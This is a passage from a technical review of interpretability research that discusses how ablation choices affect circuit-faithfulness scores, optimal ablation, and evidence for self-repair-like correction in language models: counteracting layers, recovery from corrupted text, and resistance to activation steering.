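In this experiment, the IOI circuit has a faithfulness gap of 1.44, which is the drop in performance when everything outside the circuit is ablated. Wang and colleagues got 0.46 for the same circuit, but they replaced ablated outputs with averages instead of single outputs, and they kept each head active only at the token positions where it has a role in the circuit.

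In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) list six choices that define an ablation: how finely to divide the model, whether to ablate whole components or the connections between them, what replacement value to use, which token positions to change, whether to destroy or restore the clean signal, and whether to make the change in the circuit or in everything else. No two of the seven earlier studies they compared had made the same six choices.

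When they varied the test of the IOI circuit, the score changed in several ways:

- **Components or connections.** Ablating a component changes what every later part receives from it, while ablating a connection changes what one later part receives. Ablating connections gave much higher scores.
- **Replacement value.** Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation.
- **Token positions.** Ablating heads outside the circuit at every position, without distinguishing positions within the circuit, gave lower scores.
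- **Size of the reference set.** Averaging over more three-name sentences raised the score.

The original test gave a score of 87%. Ablating connections at specific positions most closely matches what Wang and colleagues claimed about the circuit, but it gave a median score well above 100%. Other combinations gave scores below zero.

A circuit's score also depends on whether we average the margins before or after dividing the circuit's by the model's. Suppose the model's margins on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Averaging first gives 2.5 for both, so the circuit scores 100%. Scoring each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, an average of 137.5%. The first method hides the fact that the circuit matches the model on neither prompt. Miller and colleagues found that scores do vary this much between prompts in practice. Scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up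 to 50 percentage points, and a few prompts with tiny margins scored tens of thousands of percent.

The correct circuit can depend on the ablation method. Miller and colleagues show this with a small transformer compiled from a known program that calculates the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One connection carries only each token's position, which is the same for every input of the same length. Resample ablation preserves this information, so the circuit needs the connection only under zero ablation, which removes it. Three automatic search methods had seemed to make mistakes on this model, but they found the circuit perfectly once the researchers defined the correct circuit using the same ablation as the search.

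The right ablation for a circuit in a real model depends on the question. Zero ablation suits an analyst who wants the circuit to include the parts that make the model predict a name at all, while mean ablation over similar sentences suits one who only wants to know how the model predicts the right name. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) uses mean ablation instead of activation patching because it gives much more complete circuits. A likely reason is that a value patched in from a similar prompt supplies everything the two prompts share, so the circuit doesn't have to compute it.

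Circuits that score well under one ablation can fail completely under another. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) tested its circuits with replacement activations from a corrupted prompt. Under mean ablation, a circuit of 64 connections in Gemma-3-1B and one of 512 connections in Llama-3.2-3B both had zero accuracy on a task about completing code documentation. A circuit of 512 connections in Llama-3.2-1B still reached 0.92 on the same task. The paper suggests that sensitivity to the choice of ablation grows with the number of connections ablated, which makes small circuits the most vulnerable.

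### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, argue that most ablations delete information, as intended, but can also insert false information, which the paper calls spoofing. Suppose a head normally writes "Mary" and its replacement comes from a sentence about Bob. Later layers lose the signal for Mary and also receive a signal for Bob, which may conflict with everything else they read. Some of the resulting damage is unrelated to the head's importance.

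Optimal ablation replaces a component with the constant that does the least damage:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\,\mathcal{L}\big(M_A(x, a),\, M(x)\big)\big]$$

Here $M_A(x,a)$ is the model's prediction on prompt $x$ when component $A$ always outputs $a$, $M(x)$ is its normal prediction, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far apart the two are. Because $a^*$ is the same for every prompt, it carries no information about any particular prompt. To find $a^*$, Li and Janson start from the component's average output and adjust it by gradient descent.

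Zero and mean ablation also use constants, so they can't do less damage than the best constant. Resample ablation uses a random value, so its expected damage is an average over many constants, which can't be lower than the damage from the best constant either. Any extra damage from these methods must therefore come from spoofing.

For the median head or MLP layer in GPT-2 Small on IOI, optimal ablation did 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 18% as much as resample ablation and 33% as much as mean ablation. In circuits of 1,000 connections, using optimal ablation for everything outside the circuit reduced the error by 62% compared with mean ablation and by 88% compared with resample ablation.

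Optimal ablation also narrowed the gap between the IOI circuit that Wang and colleagues built by hand and those found by automatic search. Under other ablations, automatic searches found smaller circuits with about 85% less error than the manual one. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size as the manual one had only 29% less error. Li and Janson take this as evidence that the manual circuit contains most of the right parts and that older tests overstated its error because of spoofing.

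Optimal ablation has two drawbacks for studying suppression. The damage is a distance from the model's normal prediction, so it is positive for both name movers and negative heads, and the analyst has to measure the sign of each head's effect separately. The learned constants might also reproduce some of the ablated components' effects. A constant can't vary with whether the name is Mary or John, but it could enlarge the residual stream and so make every prediction less confident, which is part of what suppressors do.

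In later tests, Mueller and colleagues used optimal ablation to find circuits and got results similar to mean ablation. On IOI in GPT-2 Small, attribution patching had a CMD of 0.30 with optimal ablation, 0.29 with mean ablation and 0.03 with replacement values from a corrupted prompt. The benchmark also uses corrupted prompts for scoring, which favours circuits found that way. Li and Janson recommend learning the constants together with the circuit, which Mueller and colleagues didn't do.

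*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) used a harder test: whether a circuit makes the same mistakes as the model. Using jointly learned constants as replacement values improved agreement for some circuits on the documentation task, but large gaps remained on IOI. Adding 63 head-position pairs to the circuit helped far more, raising agreement with the model on its errors from 14.2% to 75.1%. The low starting figure suggests the circuit was missing real components, which no choice of replacement value can fix.

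### A sample report for the negative heads

A published effect is useful only if readers can tell what the researchers measured. The table is a sample report for the two negative name movers. The joint effect comes from Wang and colleagues, and the other effects come from Vaidyanathan and colleagues.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Heads | L10H7 and L11H10 in GPT-2 Small |
| Task | IOI, 1,000 pairs of prompts |
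| Measure | Right name's logit minus the repeated name's |
| Sign | Positive if the intervention raises this margin |
| Ablation | Resample: the head's output on the paired prompt |
| Reference inputs | Same template, with three new names and no repetition |
| Later parts | Live: later heads, MLP layers and normalisation all respond |
| Single effects (95% confidence interval) | L10H7: +1.25 ± 0.06; L11H10: +0.83 ± 0.04 |
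| Reverse test: clean output restored in the three-name prompt | L10H7: −1.61; L11H10: −0.85 |
| Effects with S-inhibition head L8H6 already ablated | L10H7: +0.62; L11H10: +0.41 |
| Effect with the three name movers already ablated | L10H7: −0.27 |
| Joint effect of the pair | +0.97 (from 3.10 to 4.07), under mean ablation with only the circuit's heads active |

The two single effects add up to +2.08, more than twice the joint effect, but the comparison isn't valid because the single and joint measurements used different ablations and had the other heads in different states. A new study should ablate the pair under the same conditions as the single heads.

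It should also repeat the single ablations with later parts frozen. L11H10 suppresses more when L10H7 is missing, so the +1.25 measured without freezing probably understates how much L10H7 itself reduces the margin. Freezing L11H10 at its normal output would show by how much.

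## When models correct steering, corrupted text and their own earlier layers

Most evidence for self-repair comes from experiments that delete part of a model. If the same responses happen in normal use, correction should occur in intact models too.

A model corrects a disturbance by the same mechanism as self-repair only if a later component changes its output because of the disturbance, in a direction that offsets it. A right answer alone doesn't show this, because the disturbed part may have mattered little, or the model may have had another route to the answer.

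### Layers that counteract the layer before

The closest match comes from models running normally on ordinary text. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, took everything a layer's heads and MLP add to the residual stream at one token, $c_i$, and compared it with what the next layer adds:

$$\cos(c_i, c_{i+1}) = \frac{c_i\cdot c_{i+1}}{\|c_i\|\,\|c_{i+1}\|}$$

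The result is 1 if the two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions. If layers only added new information or strengthened what was already there, the average should be zero or positive.

In five of seven model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), the average for neighbouring layers was typically between −0.3 and −0.15, and in places as low as −0.4. Layers further apart were mostly unrelated or positively related. Patrawala and colleagues call this pattern the Transformer Layer Correction Mechanism. It is strongest in the first two thirds of the layers and absent from GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models.

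A cosine of −0.2 is far from what chance would produce in 4,096 dimensions, but the overlap is modest. If two layers write vectors of equal length with this cosine, the second cancels a fifth of the first.

The pattern develops during pretraining. In OLMo 7B, Patrawala and colleagues found no consistent sign of it 5% of the way through training. By 21% it had appeared in the middle layers, and it later strengthened and spread. The number of corrections varies with the text. If any cosine below −0.1 counts as a correction, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 12.4 corrections on a newline token and 7.6 on "sustainability". Each additional 1,000 tokens of context added about one correction per token, which suggests that the mechanism helps process context.

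A negative cosine doesn't prove that one layer responds to the other, since both could be reacting to something earlier. Patrawala and colleagues therefore rescaled the first layer's contribution to the next layer's input, from zero to twice its normal size. The next layer's opposition increased nearly linearly with the size of that contribution. When they removed the contribution, the next layer often wrote in the same direction as the missing output, especially early in the network.

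This is how a counterweight behaves, and it is good evidence that some intact models already contain the kind of response that looks like repair after an ablation. However, the experiment measured directions in the residual stream, so it doesn't show that the response would restore an answer. Patrawala and colleagues also warn that the most extreme settings are unnatural and that compensation there may have a different cause. The mechanism can't explain all self-repair, because GPT-2 self-repairs without it.

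### What selective cancelling means for additive methods

The next layer doesn't weaken everything equally. Patrawala and colleagues studied this with the layer's Jacobian, a matrix that describes how its output changes after a small change to its input. Suppose the input changes by $\Delta$ and the layer responds with $\lambda\Delta$. The stream after that layer has then changed by

$$\Delta + \lambda\Delta = (1+\lambda)\,\Delta$$

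A $\lambda$ of −1 erases the change, 0 leaves it alone and 0.5 makes it 50% larger. For the fifty directions that explained the most variance in the previous layer's output, the values clustered around −1 and 0.5 where correction was present and around 0 where it was absent. A correcting layer therefore seems to erase some directions and strengthen others, which could explain why the overall cosine is only modestly negative. However, these fifty directions account for little more than 15% of the variance in the output, and the Jacobian is reliable only for small changes.

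Patrawala and colleagues suggest that one layer writes several candidate features and the next removes the unsuitable ones, though they didn't test this. At the token "202" in "1,808,202", for instance, a layer might write "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next might remove the first two.

The residual stream is still a sum, but one layer can remove what an earlier layer wrote before later layers read it. A direct-effect score then gives the earlier layer full credit for the removed output and makes the layer that removed it look suppressive. Scoring the two layers together avoids both errors.

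A sparse autoencoder trained on a single layer has a similar problem, because it can't separate lasting features from those the next layer will erase. Patrawala and colleagues connect this to an earlier finding that more than half of a model's active features had labels that were irrelevant or only vaguely related to the text. Poor labelling could also explain that finding. Patrawala and colleagues see an advantage in transcoders, which learn to predict a layer's output from its input and so can represent a correction that depends on that input.

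*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) reports that the full residual streams at neighbouring layers often have a cosine close to 1, so comparing them would hide the effect. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) instead compares each layer's output with the whole stream and treats negative values as erasure. This test can detect a layer removing what earlier layers wrote, but it doesn't show which layer wrote it.

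### Small disturbances and injected vectors

Models also tolerate small changes to their internal state. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) describes regions in the residual stream after the first layer where small changes barely affect the output, but the output changes sharply at the boundaries between regions. Untrained models don't have these regions, and the boundaries sharpen with training and model size.

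In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether this tolerance depends on meaning. In six models, they rotated the residual stream at an early layer towards a chosen direction and measured how far it had to turn before the stream near the end of the network changed substantially. Some directions represented a single concept, such as gender or wealth, and others mixed two concepts.

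The models tolerated larger changes towards the mixtures. The researchers measured the difference by fitting an exponent that equals 2 if no direction is special. It was about 2.3 for the concept directions and about 2 for random ones. For two equally sensitive concepts, an exponent of 2.3 means that a change towards an even mixture has to be about 5% larger than a change towards either concept alone to have the same effect. The difference is small, but it is what one would expect if models filter out noise while preserving meaningful signals. The experiment doesn't identify any component that responds to the disturbance, so the link to self-repair remains unproven.

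In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025) added concept vectors to the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B and report that later layers weaken the disturbance. They asked the model which of ten sentences had received the vector. It was right up to 88% of the time when they added the vector at layer 2, but no better than chance when they added it after layer 8. They attribute this to the model needing enough remaining layers to use the signal before it fades. The fading happens within one forward pass and is plausibly related to self-repair, but confirming that would require an experiment on individual components.

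### Deleting and swapping layers

Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, made much larger changes by skipping a layer or running two neighbouring layers in reverse order. The models kept 72% to 95% of their original top predictions, and the middle layers were the least sensitive. Interfering with the first layer was catastrophic in every model, and swapping the last two was equally bad in some.

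Skipping a layer is a zero ablation, so self-repair probably contributes to this robustness. But the share of unchanged predictions doesn't measure repair, because a prediction can also stay the same if the missing layer hardly affected it, or if the top token's lead was large enough to remain ahead without that layer. Detecting repair requires comparing direct and total effects.

Swapping did less harm than skipping, which makes sense because both layers still contribute. But a swap prevents the layer that now runs first from correcting its neighbour. Lad and colleagues saw similar trends on benchmarks across their models, which included Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5. If those models do have layers that correct earlier ones, their performance doesn't seem to depend heavily on the order of any one pair of middle layers.

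Lad and colleagues describe four stages of processing. In the last, which they call residual sharpening, suppressing irrelevant features narrows the prediction. Neurons that promote particular tokens are most common about 85% of the way through the network, and suppression neurons outnumber them in the final layers.

As a test, Lad and colleagues ran each layer in a block of five twice. In the second half of the network, this lowered the entropy of the prediction. But repeating a layer also repeats the neurons that promote tokens, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of suppression. At least one suppressor, L10H7 in GPT-2 Small, raises entropy instead. The late suppression neurons could contribute to self-repair through anti-erasure, but their number alone doesn't show that they do.

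### Wrong answers in the middle layers

Some apparent corrections involve no outside disturbance at all. Deng (2026), in *Wrong Before Right*, studied models that seem to favour the wrong answer in their middle layers and the right one at the end. The main test used 278 pairs of contexts, each differing only in something that reverses the answer, such as a negation. Deng applied the logit lens at each layer $\ell$ and took the difference between the two contexts:

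$$D(\ell) = \text{margin}_a(\ell) - \text{margin}_b(\ell)$$

Each margin is the logit of one answer minus the logit of the other. Subtracting the second context's margin from the first's removes any general preference for one of the words. If the final margins are 4 and −3, $D$ is 7. If the margins at a middle layer are −0.5 and 0.3, $D$ is −0.8, so the model leans the wrong way at that layer. Deng calls the largest such reversal between 25% and 90% of the way through the network the "wrong-dip".

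The logit lens can exaggerate the dip. For Llama, it gave a dip of 0.72, while a more direct test gave 0.023. Deng ran this test by moving the middle-layer state into a neutral prompt and checking which answer the model produced. In the direct test, instruction tuning enlarged the dip in Qwen2.5 models with 3 billion or more parameters but slightly reduced it in Llama-3-8B, so late correction isn't equally important in all models.

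Deng then switched off the contributions of the last 15% of layers. On the negation pairs, the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model fell only from 98% to 95%. On a second set of pairs, which tested who did what to whom, the answer changed for 29.3% of the items with the largest dips and 3.4% of those with the smallest. The last layers therefore matter more for items with large dips, but about 70% of those items kept their answers, so earlier layers must often have finished the correction.

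Models also often change their predictions between layers in general, and *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) estimates that they eventually replace 60% to 80% of their early top guesses. When final accuracy is at least 97%, as in Deng's tests, almost any change of guess in the middle layers will end in the right answer and so look like a correction. A fairer test counts changes from right to wrong as well as from wrong to right. *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) does this for models that fill in hidden tokens instead of writing from left to right, and finds that changes from wrong to right are more common in their later layers.

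On some tasks, models don't produce a wrong answer first. *The Shape of Wisdom* (2026) followed four models answering short factual questions and found only a weak trace of the answer in the first half to two thirds of the layers, after which the answer appeared at a single layer.

Deng's experiment shows that late layers help produce some answers, but not that they respond to the earlier error, as self-repair would require. They might add the same support for the right answer whatever the middle layers contained. Weakening the wrong signal in small steps and measuring what the late layers write would settle this, but no one has done it yet.

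How a model was fine-tuned can affect the result of an ablation, even when it makes little difference to the intact model's accuracy. Deng fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B in two ways, one of which penalised wrong answers in the middle layers. Both versions were at least 99.6% accurate on new items. After Deng compressed the middle layers, the version with the penalty kept 94.3% accuracy and the other 87.2%.

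### Recovery from corrupted text

In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) corrupted the input and left the model intact. They deleted words, replaced them with words such as "the" and "of", scrambled their spelling or inserted irrelevant sentences. They did not change the correct answer or, in multiple-choice questions, the options. They tested five language models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They also trained two small attention-only models to continue number sequences, and replaced 10% to 90% of the numbers in the sequences.

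To follow the recovery, they ran the corrupted input and replaced the residual stream with that of the clean run, one group of positions at a time. At the first layer of their ten-layer model, restoring a corrupted position changed the right answer's logit about 20 times as much as restoring an uncorrupted one. By the fourth or fifth layer, restoring the corrupted positions had almost no effect. The answer depended instead on the state at uncorrupted positions, especially the last one, where the model makes its prediction. The larger models showed the same shift, at depths that varied with the task.

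Garg and Beck also compared the final position's state in the clean and corrupted runs. In the ten-layer model, the cosine similarity between the two states stayed near 0.95 when the model answered correctly, and fell to about 0.40 by the last layer when it answered incorrectly. Cosine similarity was a less reliable indicator of correctness in the larger models, where right and wrong runs often had similar values.

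They then ablated attention heads in the ten-layer model by making them attend equally to all available positions. They did this in one layer at a time and averaged the results over the ten layers:

| Numbers corrupted | No heads ablated | 4 of 8 heads | 6 of 8 heads | All 8 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 94.9% | 95.0% | 93.9% | 95.3% |
| 30% | 67.0% | 68.3% | 65.3% | 65.0% |
| 50% | 22.6% | 18.9% | 20.0% | 22.5% |

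Accuracy hardly changed, so recovery probably doesn't depend on a single layer's heads. If one layer had been essential, losing it would have cut the 10% average to about 85%, unless ablating other layers helped. Heads may still be important, since those in the other nine layers kept working and may have made up for the loss. Garg and Beck didn't run this test on the larger models.

"Restoration" may also be too strong for the number sequences. In "2, 4, 6, 8, 10", a model can find the next number from any two intact neighbours, so it could ignore the corrupted entries. The fading influence of the corrupted positions fits this explanation as well as it fits repair. Garg and Beck describe recovery from corrupted text as related to self-repair but distinct from it. The evidence supports that distinction, since the input is redundant and no experiment has shown one component compensating for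 another.

The small models learned only from clean sequences, but both trained with dropout, which may have taught them to cope with missing signals.

### Resistance to steering over many tokens

Steering adds a chosen vector to the residual stream to change what a model writes. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain everyday and mathematical tasks while steering them towards an unrelated subject. In one case, Llama-3.3-70B was asked to explain how to calculate probability while being steered towards body positions. It began by describing standing, sitting and lying, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and explained probability while the steering was still on.

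McKenzie and colleagues counted a response as a recovery if the model explicitly started again and its last attempt scored higher than its first. Another language model identified the attempts and scored them from 0 to 100. Llama-3.3-70B recovered in 3.8% of responses, while Llama-3.1-8B and three Gemma 2 models each did so in less than 1%. The models also differ in architecture and training, so the comparison doesn't show that size caused the difference.

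The recovery rate depends on steering strength. McKenzie and colleagues adjusted the strength for each vector so that first attempts averaged about 30 points. When they instead changed it for all the vectors together, the recovery rate peaked at only 1.0%. Weak steering leaves little to correct, and very strong steering makes the text incoherent.

They also searched for internal features linked to recovery. Using a sparse autoencoder, they compared answers paired with the right question and answers paired with the wrong one, and picked 26 features that differed. Removing these features made recovery less common:

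| Llama-3.3-70B | Started again | Started again and improved |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0% | 0% |
| Steering | 7.4% | 3.8% |
| Steering, 26 features removed | 5.5% | 2.8% |
| Steering, 26 random features removed | 7.9% | 4.2% |
| Steering, with an instruction to get back on track | 31.7% | 14.8% |

The random features were about as active as the chosen ones, so the drop isn't a general effect of removing features. Still, almost three quarters of the recoveries remained without the chosen features. About half of the 26 features were no more active on off-topic text than on relevant text, so the paper's name for them, "off-topic detectors", fits only some of the group.

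Recovery of this kind happens over many forward passes, one for each token the model writes. Once the off-topic words are in the context, the model can process them in later passes just as it would a user's mistake. Self-repair after ablation is a different process, even though both end in a better answer, because it has to happen within a single pass, before the model has written anything it could check. To test what triggers a restart, one could give the model the same off-topic opening with the steering switched off. If it restarted just as often, the written words would be enough to explain the recovery.

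### Reading the result of an intervention

When steering has little effect, the vector may be irrelevant to the behaviour, later layers may have removed it, or the model may have gone off topic and then recovered. To detect removal within a forward pass, an analyst can measure how much of the vector remains after each later layer, then check whether the effect grows when the next layer is frozen at its normal output. To detect recovery over many tokens, they can score the beginning of the response separately from the rest.

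It also helps to test several strengths. Patrawala and colleagues found that a layer's ability to correct begins to weaken once the previous layer's output is more than twice its normal size. A vector that seems to do nothing at low strength may therefore have a disproportionate effect at a higher one. This might partly explain why effective steering has sometimes required up to ten times a feature's highest natural value.

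A large effect also needs a control. Hahami and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B whether it had detected an injected vector. Vectors added at the first layer raised the logit of "YES" relative to "NO" by an average of 1.65. The same vectors raised it by 1.66 on questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment, so the increase is not evidence that the model detected the injection.
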